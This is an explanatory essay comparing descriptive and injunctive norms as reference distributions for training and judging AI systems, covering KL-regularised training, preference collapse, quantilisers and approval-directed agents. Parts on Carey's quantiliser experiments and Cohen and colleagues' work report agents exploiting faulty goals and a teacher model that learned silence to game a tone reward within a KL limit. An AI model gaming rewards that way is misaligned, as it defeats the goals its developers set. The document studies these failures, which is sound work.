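# Descriptive versus injunctive norms as the reference for AI behaviour

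## The two kinds of norm and the idea of a reference distribution

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a community share. Social psychologists distinguish two kinds. A descriptive norm is what members of a community commonly do in a situation. An injunctive norm is what they approve of, disapprove of or demand of one another. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because developers use records of human behaviour to train and judge AI systems, and a record can capture either kind of norm.

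What people do and what they approve of can differ, as when pedestrians cross on a red light. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that late in the evening, at a quiet crossing, 70 of every 100 pedestrians cross on red when no car is coming, but 80 of the same 100 say they disapprove of doing so. A company now wants a delivery robot that behaves at crossings the way people do. If the robot copies what pedestrians do, it will usually cross on red. If it follows what they approve of, it will wait. Both readings are reasonable, since a robot that waits while everyone else crosses may get in the way, and one that crosses may draw complaints, including from people who cross on red themselves.

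The size of the gap and the reasons for it differ from place to place. *French pedestrians see green light, even when it's red* (AFP, 2017) reports on a study of French and Japanese pedestrians at red lights. It quotes the explanation that people in Japan care more about the opinion of others than people in France do, but do not fear a ticket more. A single quoted remark is weak evidence about causes, but if it is right, an injunctive norm explains much of how pedestrians behave at the Japanese crossing. Someone who only counted crossings would see the effect of that norm without learning the reason for it.

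### A reference distribution and its three uses

A reference distribution is a set of probabilities over the possible actions in a situation, taken from a community. It is written p(action | situation, community), where the vertical bar means "given", and the probabilities add up to one. They change with the situation (for example, when a child is waiting at the kerb) and with the community (for example, Japan instead of France).

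At the invented crossing, a conduct-based reference, which comes from how often members perform each action, gives walking a probability of 0.7 and waiting 0.3. An approval-based reference, which comes from how much members approve of each action, gives walking a much lower probability. The exact figure depends on how one converts approval ratings into probabilities, since a person can approve of several actions at once, or of none. Either kind of distribution contains more information than the norm it reflects. The descriptive norm at this crossing is to walk, but a robot that sampled its behaviour from the conduct-based reference would wait three times in ten.

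Developers and researchers use reference distributions in three ways. One use is as a target to imitate. The most familiar example is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It learns to give each possible next word roughly the probability that people would write it there. Such a model imitates writing, and how people write about crossing on red may match neither how often they do it nor what they think of it.

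A reference distribution can also serve as an anchor during training. In KL-regularised training, a developer rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from the reference. The heavier the penalty, the closer the model stays to the reference and the less the reward shapes it. The reference is often a copy of the model from before this stage, so it reflects the human community indirectly, through the text and example answers on which developers trained that copy.

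The remaining use of a reference distribution is for comparison. Researchers collect human responses and the system's responses to the same situations and compare them, without training the system towards the human distribution. For example, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares six language models with 100 human participants on three simulated tasks: navigating a drone in uncertain wind, assigning urgency levels to patients, and allocating an investment portfolio. In each task, each person or model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action from an ordered scale. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve from the rated risk to the chosen action, which separates how dangerous a situation looks to a participant from how much danger the participant will accept. The area under the curve gives a score between 1 (most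 cautious) and 5 (most aggressive). Most of the models behaved consistently when the same conditions were repeated, and the models as a group covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did.

Part of such a gap can come from sample size, since a sample of six usually spans a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. More importantly, the hundred people supplied choices, so the yardstick is conduct, though only in a simulation. If the researchers had instead asked the same people how much risk a triage system ought to take, the answers might have bunched together or centred somewhere else, and a model that looked unusually cautious compared with the choices might have looked ordinary.

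### How researchers define the norms

The terms "descriptive norm" and "injunctive norm" come from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). Social scientists at the time disagreed about whether norms explain behaviour at all, because the evidence was mixed. Cialdini and colleagues argued that norms do have a substantial effect, but that researchers could see it only after separating "what most others do" (descriptive) from "what most others approve or disapprove" (injunctive), since the two sometimes work against each other. They also argued that a norm affects behaviour when a person's attention is on it, and tested the theory with experiments on littering.

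In this theory, the two kinds of norm also motivate people differently. People do what most others do because it is evidence of what works. For example, if everyone leaves the station by the side exit, the main exit is probably shut. People do what most others approve of because approval is a reward and disapproval is a punishment. An AI system need not have either motive, but its designers still get different things from copying each norm. Copying what people do passes on whatever practical knowledge they have, along with their shortcuts, while copying what they approve of passes on what they want from one another, whether or not they manage it themselves.

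Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, bases her account on what a person expects. Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis summarise it in *Why Was I Sanctioned?*, published in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. A pedestrian at the quiet crossing can believe both "the others are about to walk" and "they think I should wait".

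Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than Cialdini does. For her, a pattern of behaviour is a descriptive norm only if people prefer to follow it because they expect others to follow it, as with a fashion. A social norm, such as queueing, also depends on normative expectations. A habit that each person would keep up alone is neither, however common. This distinction matters for an AI system that learns from frequencies, because a frequency does not show whether people are responding to one another or just happen to like the same thing.

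Normative expectations also can't be observed directly. Lloyd and Lewis list the usual substitutes. People assume that a stable pattern of behaviour has an expectation behind it, infer one from sanctions (reactions that reward or punish an act), or are told about it outright. Each substitute can mislead. Some punishments are errors, late reactions or plain revenge, and some norms never produce a visible punishment. Explicit instructions can be wrong, biased or malicious. So the data behind an approval-based reference will nearly always be a proxy for approval.

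In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) combine both elements in one definition. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community (i) in fact follow the instruction (prevalence) and (ii) demand of each other that they follow it (normative demand). Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people do not demand it of one another. Sanctions often follow when someone breaks a norm, but the definition does not require them, since a community might never have needed any.

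Demand comes in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required". Malle, Bello and Scheutz place it on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). They expect demand and prevalence generally to rise and fall together, but they do not think either reduces to the other. Demand can stay strong while compliance declines, and compliance can be high under weak demand if people gain enough from conforming.

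The two-part definition fits queueing better than it fits the red light. At the invented crossing, most people demand that others wait, but most people cross on red, so condition (ii) holds and condition (i) arguably fails. Read strictly, the definition then yields no norm against crossing on red, only a demand that most people no longer follow. In Cialdini's terms, there are two conflicting norms. His terms are more useful for choosing a reference, because the choice only matters when what people do differs from what they approve of.

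Malle, Bello and Scheutz mention one way of keeping both quantities in a single representation, in which the degree of demand is the estimate and prevalence sets its uncertainty. This gives priority to the injunctive norm, because an agent built that way would act on what people demand and use what people do only to decide how confident to be.

### What is easily mistaken for a norm

Three other things get mixed up with these norms, and a question about crossing on red can land on any of them.

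A person's private opinion can differ from the injunctive norm in their community. A pedestrian may think that crossing an empty road is harmless and still tell off a stranger who does it in front of children. The community's injunctive norm includes what members demand aloud as well as what they think. Researchers can estimate it by adding up private opinions, but the estimate will be wrong wherever people enforce rules that they do not personally hold.

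A survey that asks how many of your neighbours would disapprove measures people's perceptions of others, which can be wrong. Malle, Bello and Scheutz allow for this by treating the believed prevalence of a norm as separate from its actual rate. In the extreme case, called pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Psychologists have good reason to study perceptions, because people act on the norms they believe exist. But a designer who wants to know what a community approves of needs to measure the approval itself, because a survey of perceptions may give the wrong answer.

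Traffic psychologists measure several of these separately. *Socio-Cognitive Determinants of Pedestrians' Intention to Cross on a Red Light Signal* has different questionnaire scales for the descriptive norm, the subjective norm (in this tradition, what the people who matter to the respondent would want) and the personal norm (the respondent's own sense of obligation). A dataset with a single column headed "norm" could contain any of the three.

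The last is what is actually right. A community can do something, approve of it and be wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of smoking in enclosed spaces, which was once normal in much of the world. Choosing the injunctive norm as the reference therefore does not determine what is right. It gives a system the community's standards, including its prejudices, instead of the community's habits.

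### "Descriptive" ethics and descriptive norms

The same paper uses the word "descriptive" in a way that can mislead. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgements of everyday situations, and they call their approach descriptive ethics. They mean that they record moral beliefs people hold ("people think abandoning babies is bad") without asserting that the beliefs are correct. In this sense, the opposite of "descriptive" is "prescriptive".

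Their training data consist of judgements attached to actions, typically entries such as "it's rude" paired with "running the blender at 5am". Jiang and colleagues call such entries descriptive norms, using "descriptive" to refer to the researchers' stance. Cialdini applies the word to the content of the record, and in his sense the entry is plainly injunctive, since it records disapproval and not how many people run blenders at dawn.

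"Normative" also has two meanings, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Philosophers use it for what one ought to do, while social scientists also use it for the dominant behaviour in a population, which is close to the opposite. Jiang and colleagues still slip between the two, writing in one passage that Delphi learns from the statistically dominant "behaviors" in its data and in another that it learns from the dominant answers to moral questions. The second description is the accurate one, since the data contain answers. The safest way to check any dataset with one of these labels is to read a few entries and see whether they record acts or verdicts.

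### How often the choice goes unstated

Much of the research on aligning language models is unclear about which norm it refers to. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) reviews work on making AI behaviour socially desirable. It covers 281 papers, selected from 37,260 abstracts dated 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research. Dönmez and Falenska distinguish the alignment target, which is the behaviour a system should show (such as safety or fairness), from the normative concept, which is the values, morals or norms that make the behaviour desirable. They found that papers often leave the normative concept unspecified or conflate it with the target.

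When annotators labelled each paper's target, the most frequent label was "underspecified". This result is separate from the finding about normative concepts, because the label concerns the behaviour wanted, not the norm behind it. The annotators also worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may be clearer in the full text. The finding about normative concepts comes from a closer reading of every paper in the groups on values, morals and culture, and a selection of the rest.

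The largest group in the review, 75 papers, treats alignment as optimising for preferences. Dönmez and Falenska observe that these papers mostly model values, morals and norms indirectly, through preference ratings. A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers could be choosing what she would have said, what she approves of, or what she thinks the company wants to hear, and the rating would be the same in each case. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that authors state the target and the normative concept separately and say whose judgements the data represent. For a reference distribution, authors would also need to say whether its probabilities come from what those people do or from what they approve of.

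## What the choice changes in the mathematics

Counting how often people take each action gives a reference distribution. A survey of approval (or a count of upvotes) gives only a separate score for each action, because one person can approve of several actions or of none. A designer therefore has to pick a rule that turns the scores into probabilities, and different rules give noticeably different references from the same answers.

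### Approval as a curve over actions

Social psychologists have long had a way to record approval without converting it to probabilities. Jackson (1963), in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, calls it the return potential model. It plots approval against possible actions, so the curve shows what reaction a person could expect for each action in a given situation. Jackson collected such curves from staff in four state mental hospitals. The staff read a short description of a situation, such as a patient asking his psychiatrist for three days' leave with his visiting wife, then rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from "approve highly" to "disapprove highly".

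The highest point of the curve is the ideal behaviour, and people often call that point the norm. Jackson preferred to treat the whole curve as the norm, because it also shows what the group forbids. He used "expect" to mean demand rather than predict, so the curve represents what others demand of a person, since one can predict an act without caring whether it happens.

Researchers who use the model summarise a curve with a few measures. The range of tolerable behaviour is the set of actions that members on balance approve of. Intensity is how far the average ratings are from indifference, in either direction, across all the actions. Agreement, which the literature calls crystallisation, is how closely the members' ratings cluster. Groups can have the same intensity but different levels of agreement. If half the staff strongly approve of a response and half strongly disapprove, the average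 rating is at indifference, as it would be if nobody cared.

A designer who converts the curve into probabilities loses most of this information. A flat curve gives every action the same probability, whether the members warmly approve of all the actions or have no opinion about any of them. Jackson would say that there is hardly a norm in the second case.

### Four references from one road

Suppose that 10% of drivers on a road travel at 50 km/h, 30% at 55, 40% at 60 and 20% at 65. When researchers ask the local community which speeds are acceptable, 95% accept 50 km/h, 70% accept 55, 35% accept 60 and 10% accept 65. A designer could use these figures to build at least four references for a self-driving van.

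| Reference | 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 60 km/h | 65 km/h | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 58.5 |
| Normalised approval | 45.2% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 54.0 |
| Conduct weighted by approval | 20.4% | 45.2% | 30.1% | 4.3% | 55.9 |
| Conduct restricted to majority-approved speeds | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 53.75 |

Normalised approval is each speed's approval figure divided by the sum of all the approval figures, which is 210. Conduct weighted by approval multiplies each speed's share of drivers by its approval (for 55 km/h, 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21) and rescales the products to add up to one. The restricted reference excludes 60 and 65 km/h, which most people reject, and keeps the remaining drivers in their original proportions of one to three.

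The mean speeds differ by less than 5 km/h, but the share of fast trips varies much more. A van that samples from conduct drives at 65 km/h on one trip in five. With normalised approval it does so on about one trip in 21, and with the restricted reference it never does.

Normalised approval has two awkward properties, although it looks like the purest way to follow the injunctive norm. First, it doesn't reflect the level of approval. If every approval figure in the survey were halved, the reference would stay the same, even though the community would now reject all four speeds. Second, it depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the designer splits "50 km/h" into "50 in the left lane" and "50 in the right lane", and 95% of people accept each. The total is now 305, the two versions of 50 together get 62% of the probability instead of 45%, and the mean speed drops to 52.8, although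 nobody's opinion has changed. A reference based on conduct, whether or not it is weighted by approval, avoids this second problem because the drivers who choose 50 are divided between the two lanes. This is a purely formal reason to take the starting probabilities from conduct and adjust them by approval.

Another common rule, the softmax, gives each action a weight of exp(score/T), where T is called the temperature. With the survey figures (as fractions) as scores, the mean speed is 55.7 at T = 1, 52.2 at T = 0.25 and 50.4 at T = 0.1. The survey does not determine T. Intensity of feeling is the natural basis for choosing it, since strong feelings would justify a low temperature, but yes-or-no answers about acceptability do not measure intensity.

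### Conduct tilted by approval

KL-regularised training combines a reference with a score in a similar way. Write p(a) for the probability that the trained system takes action a, ref(a) for its probability in the reference, and r(a) for its reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) log[p(a)/ref(a)].

The sum before the minus sign is the average reward. The sum after β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals the reference and grows as p gives more probability to actions that are rare under the reference. The number β determines how strongly departures from the reference are penalized.

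*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

r(a) − β(log[p(a)/ref(a)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference is conduct and the reward is approval, the best policy is therefore conduct tilted by approval. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reads the same formula as an update of beliefs, in which the reference is the prior and the reward plays the part of evidence. On the road, the drivers' habits would be the starting opinion about how to drive, and the community's approval would revise it.

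With approval as the reward, the mean speed in the example is 57.3 at β = 1, 54.0 at β = 0.25 and 51.1 at β = 0.1. The mean approaches 50, the most approved speed, as β shrinks towards zero, and returns towards 58.5 as β grows.

Two of the four references in the table are special cases of the formula. If the reward is the logarithm of approval and β is 1, the tilt equals approval, and the result is conduct weighted by approval. If the reward is one for majority-approved speeds and zero for the rest, the result approaches the restricted reference as β approaches zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the equivalent object for language models the filtered model, in which every output is valid and the valid outputs keep the ranking they had in the base model. According to the paper, a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case training with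 a small β pushes it towards a handful of valid outputs. In the road example, the van would end up driving at a single acceptable speed instead of mixing the two as the drivers do.

A zero in the reference excludes an action completely, while a low reward only makes it less likely. So if conduct is the reference and approval is the reward, the system never does what nobody does, but it can still do things people disapprove of, only less often. A designer who wants disapproval to be a firm limit should put approval in the reference, or filter actions by it, and use the reward for something else, such as arriving on time.

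### Approved actions that nobody performs

Suppose that 98% of the community would accept driving at 45 km/h but no driver ever goes that slowly. The weight of 45 km/h is then 0 × exp(0.98/β), which is zero for every β, so a system anchored to what drivers actually do will not choose that speed, however strongly people approve of it.

Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so a literal zero is unusual. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that KL regularisation prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. If one driver in a thousand goes at 45 and β = 0.1, a setting at which approval already dominates the choice among the other speeds, the van would choose 45 on only about 1% of its trips. For 45 to overtake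 50, which is slightly less approved but a hundred times more common, β would have to fall below about 0.0065. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same effect in models trained on problems with checkable answers, where solutions that the reference model rarely produces stay suppressed because the update multiplies the reference, and exploration remains within what that model already does. Rare actions are at a further disadvantage because training can reward an action only after the system has tried it.

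In principle, a designer can correct for this with the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that training recovers a chosen target exactly if the reward includes a bonus for actions the reference underweights and a penalty for those it overweights. The bonus needed is β × log(target/reference), which grows without limit as the action becomes rarer under the reference. Computing it requires knowing both distributions, and a designer who knows both could build the target directly.

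### Collapse towards one answer

Reward maximisation disadvantages minority preferences even without a reference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on such ratings and then trains the language model to score well on it. With no penalty for moving away from a reference, the trained model would give the majority's answer every time.

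A KL penalty softens this but brings in the reference model's own biases. For two answers, and with β set to 1, Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model's probability of giving each answer is proportional to the reference's probability times the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. If the reference picks apples 80% of the time, the trained model will pick them about 90% of the time. If the reference picks apples only 20% of the time, the trained model will pick them about 37% of the time, even though most people prefer them. When the reference gives one answer essentially all the weight, the raters' preferences stop mattering, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. A small β drives the model towards whatever scores highest, but a lopsided reference can drive it towards an answer most raters reject, if that answer was already common.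 The reference has this effect even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

In the two small models that Xiao and colleagues examined, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference often assigned nearly all the probability to one of two answers generated from the same prompt, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible, since each added word lowers a text's probability. If so, much of the reference's apparent preference reflects neither what people do nor what they approve of.

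Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The optimum is then proportional to exp(reward) and reproduces the raters' proportions. In OPT-1.3B this version produced gibberish. Its perplexity, which is generally low for fluent text, was 2,344, against about 7 with ordinary training. Without a reference, nothing separated sensible answers from the vast number of meaningless strings, which the reward model scored unreliably. Xiao and colleagues then matched the raters only among answers that are reasonably likely under the reference, and used the reference as before for the rest. On their own divergence measure, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. In this version the reference determines which answers are candidates, and approval alone sets the proportions among them.

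Other work attributes the problem to the objective itself. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compares base and post-trained models, cites a result by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) that standard KL-regularised training can only specify targets with a single peak, so it inherently reduces diversity. That claim is too strong when stated so generally. By the formula above, two equally rewarded actions keep the ratio they had in the reference, so the target can keep both peaks of a two-peaked reference. But rewards are rarely equal, and the usual small values of β magnify slight differences.

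*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term only opposes. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, does not remove the pressure either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, in this case, the combined probability of all actions except the best is at most β times their combined reference probability, divided by the reward gap between the best and second-best actions. On the invented road at β = 0.01, all speeds other than 50 have a combined probability of at most 3.6%.

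Whether these effects count as bias depends on the designer's purpose. If the aim is to adjust conduct by approval, the product of the two is the intended result. But if the system is meant to reflect how approval divides across the community, multiplying by conduct distorts that division, and so does a small β.

### Quantilisers and what their bound is worth

A quantiliser uses the reference in a way that limits how much any single action can gain. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea as an alternative to agents that always take the best-scoring action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the procedure, which runs as follows:

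1. Take a reference distribution over actions.
2. Score each action with the stated goal and sort them from best to worst.
3. Go down the list until the actions passed hold a total reference probability of q.
4. Sample from those actions in proportion to their reference probabilities, counting only part of the last one if it straddles the cut-off.

Suppose a delivery firm wants its van to arrive early, so faster is better, and sets q to 0.5. With conduct as the reference, the top half consists of all the drivers at 65 (20% of all drivers) and three-quarters of those at 60 (another 30%). The van therefore drives at 65 on 40% of trips and at 60 on the rest, averaging 62. With the restricted reference and the same goal and q, the top half is entirely at 55, so the van always drives at 55.

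Since step 4 divides by q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference. Now take any cost that is never negative, including one that the designer forgot to put into the goal. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives the bound:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the reference.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, states that sampling from the top 10% leads to at most 10 times the loss of following the reference, and sampling from the top 1% to at most 100 times. As Carey explains the condition behind this, a teacher may leave something out of the stated goal as long as the demonstrations handle it properly. For example, drivers may never mention that they slow down near a school, but if they do slow down, the reference contains that behaviour. An agent that takes actions with zero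 reference probability has no such protection, and its hidden losses can be unlimited.

The bound is a multiple of the reference's expected harm, so it is only as informative as our knowledge of that harm, which gives conduct an advantage as the reference. A standard rule of thumb is that if no events occur in n trials, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a million recorded trips include no serious crash, the crash rate is at most about 3 per million, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 stays below about 30 per million. If people have tried a universally approved driving style only 100 times, also without a crash, its crash rate could be up to about 3%. The quantiliser's limit is then about 30%, even though the approved style may well be safer.

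Filtering conduct by approval keeps most of this advantage. On the invented road, majority-approved speeds account for 40% of driving, so restricting the reference to them makes no speed more than 2.5 times as common as before. Expected harm under the restricted reference is therefore at most 2.5 times that under actual conduct, and a quantiliser built on it raises the limit to 2.5/q times. The factor grows as compliance falls. If only 1% of drivers behaved acceptably, it would be 100, even before the quantiliser multiplied it by 1/q. Normalised approval has no general limit, because it can give a large probability to something people almost never do.

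The guarantee has gaps even when the record is good. The record describes people acting one at a time, and a thousand vans that all make the same choice may cause harm that no single driver ever caused. Choices also compound. An agent that quantilises three decisions in a row at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it was in the record, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on hidden benefits. If an action can be better or worse than its score by any amount, only plain imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

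Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and a deliberately faulty goal. In all three, an agent that simply maximised the goal exploited the fault and did badly, while the quantilisers did better. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in a car task and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, and it limits how bad the outcome can get without ensuring an improvement.

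### Choosing by approval alone

An agent can also choose actions without a reference. An approval-directed agent, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It needs no rule for turning ratings into probabilities, because it only has to find the highest one.

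Plain imitation would make the van drive as the human drivers do, averaging 58.5 km/h and going 65 on one trip in five. An approval-directed van with the community as its overseer would always drive at 50, or at 45 if that option were available and 98% accepted it. So the zero-weight problem disappears, and the agent can do approved things that nobody has yet done, including things people fail to do out of laziness or lack of skill.

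This choice gives up all the protections that the reference provided. An overseer's rating covers only what the overseer notices or can foresee, whereas conduct includes precautions that people take without thinking about them. Choosing the action with the highest estimated rating also tends to select for errors, because if the estimate for one bad action among thousands is mistakenly too high, that action may well be chosen. Christiano's phrase "considered at length" is meant to help, but it also replaces the community's ordinary injunctive norm with predictions of what one person would think after reflection, and nobody can check most of those predictions.

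### When the reference is itself a guess

So far the reference has been a known distribution. In practice, developers use KL regularisation to keep a system close to a model that has learned to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the constraint much weaker. If people never take an action, its probability under their true conduct is zero, and no system KL-regularised to that conduct will take it. But in an unfamiliar situation, a learned imitator has too little data to rule out every action people would never take, so it must give some probability to such actions. A reward-seeking agent can then seek them out.

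Their central theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and assigns more probability to simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. The data so far fit both equally well, so the twin keeps a share of the probability that depends only on how much extra code is needed to describe the switch. An agent can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and then behave as the twin predicts, with only a modest, one-off increase in KL divergence. More data about people barely helps. The safe limit on divergence rises only as simple unprecedented events run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

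Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The system played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone, with a fixed limit on KL divergence from the base model over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats (a unit of divergence), it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and once the silence had started, continuing it added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the system stayed silent only part of the time. Switching to something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations uses roughly 10 nats, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent in response to the student's remarks. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the base model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat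 system and 89% with the 20-nat system.

The experiment's final analysis includes only six trained agents, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so one link in the theoretical argument remains untested. Still, a conduct-based reference is too strict if it uses the true distribution, which excludes good actions that nobody performs, and too lax if it uses the learned copy, which lets in bad ones.

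Approval data can help with the lax part. An action that never happens is missing from a record of conduct, but people can still say they disapprove of it. Most teachers would condemn stonewalling an anxious student, and a system would learn more about this from a few such judgements than from 22,000 ordinary transcripts. But a model of approval also has to generalise to new situations, and it can be wrong there too.

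Cohen and colleagues propose a different fix, which still uses human conduct as the reference. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the true account of human behaviour is among those hypotheses, anything people would never do gets zero probability. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a person for help. In theory, it needs to ask less and less often. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale.

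## Arguments for conduct and arguments for approval

Each norm had one clear advantage in the mathematics. A norm based on conduct comes with a record of the harms of that conduct, and a norm based on approval can favour good actions that nobody performs. Neither advantage settles which norm an AI system ought to follow, and the arguments about that come from law, sociology and philosophy as well as computer science.

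### What common practice has in its favour

People have already tried what they commonly do, and they know roughly what results. If a firm's dispatchers have handled late deliveries the same way for ten years, the firm can look up how many customers complained and how much it paid in refunds.

A good record can still mislead people, because a group can drift away from a safe standard without immediate harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, a seal failed and all seven crew members died. By the rule of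 thumb used above for crash rates, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to about one in eight, so the record justified much less confidence than people drew from it.

This kind of drift is a problem for approval too. The damage became normal because the people in charge came to accept it, and if surveyed in 1985, they might well have endorsed the next flight. On the night before the launch, some engineers at the company that built the boosters objected because of the cold, but their managers overruled them. Only dissenters like these, outsiders or the original design standard can protect against drift, and averaging a group's current approval can leave all three with little or no influence.

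Another argument for conduct is that it reflects knowledge nobody has written down. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by following every rule to the letter. Railway staff carry out each prescribed check in full, clerks send back every form with a trivial mistake, and the service becomes very slow. Normal service depends on staff knowing which checks matter today and which mistakes they can fix themselves. A system picks up some of this knowledge by imitating them. If it followed the handbook instead, it would cause the same delays permanently.

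That is a strong argument against handbooks, but a handbook is not the injunctive norm. A work-to-rule follows the handbook, yet it puts pressure on an employer because managers and passengers disapprove of it. The way researchers collect approval data affects how much unwritten knowledge the data contain. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Nobody can state the right distance precisely, but people mostly agree on whether a particular person is standing too close. Ratings of particular cases can therefore capture expectations that researchers would miss if they asked people for rules. Conduct is still the better source for practical skills, because a record of a woodworker's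 movements shows how to make a chair and people's approval of the finished chair does not.

Common conduct is also easy for others to predict. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent, or mainly because others do it. In their thought experiment, if someone edited your memories so that people had always greeted each other with "duck duck duck" instead of "hello", you would start saying it too. When people follow a convention, anyone who knows it can predict what the next person will do. Driving would be impossible without this predictability.

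The argument is much weaker where people are divided. At the invented crossing, a robot that samples from human conduct walks seven times in ten, so an approaching driver can't tell what it will do. A robot that always waits is easier to predict once drivers know that it always waits. People may also expect machines to follow rules that people themselves break, in which case a robot that behaved like a person would surprise them.

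The last argument for conduct is that people's professed standards can be hypocritical. Most of the invented pedestrians condemn crossing on red, but most also do it. They lose nothing by telling a researcher they disapprove, but obeying the rule would mean waiting a minute at an empty road. A company that holds its robot to the professed standard makes it slower than a human courier for the sake of a rule that most people do not think worth obeying.

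But people also break rules they sincerely believe in because they are tired, tempted or in a hurry. These reasons don't apply to a robot, so copying the lapse gains nothing. But if people break the rule because it is impractical, the gap between conduct and approval suggests that the rule itself may be flawed. The two percentages alone do not show which explanation is right, so a designer has to find out why people break the rule before deciding which norm to copy.

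### Why frequency does not make an act right

The main argument against using conduct as the reference is that an act does not become right by being common. In *When Are Norms Prescriptive?*, Scharding and Warren (2023) accuse researchers in behavioural ethics, the empirical study of ethical behaviour in organisations, of obscuring this. In the studies they criticise, researchers tell people what most others do, observe that people do the same, and describe the result as promoting ethics. For example, fare evasion fell at a train station with posters that showed a picture of watching eyes and stated that 90% of people there bought and validated a ticket.

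For each study, Scharding and Warren ask whether the researchers identified a behaviour that people ought to adopt for reasons other than its popularity, and whether they tested if those reasons, rather than imitation, changed what people did. The ticket study passes on the first question, because the law requires a ticket, but fails on the second. Passengers may just have copied the majority. If so, a poster saying that most people travel without paying might have been equally effective at persuading them not to buy a ticket.

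Flattering labels make the confusion worse. Research on "prosocial behaviour" at work became popular in the 1980s. Researchers later realised that the term covered acts that help corruption spread, such as accounting fraud, and had to introduce a new category, "unethical prosocial behaviour".

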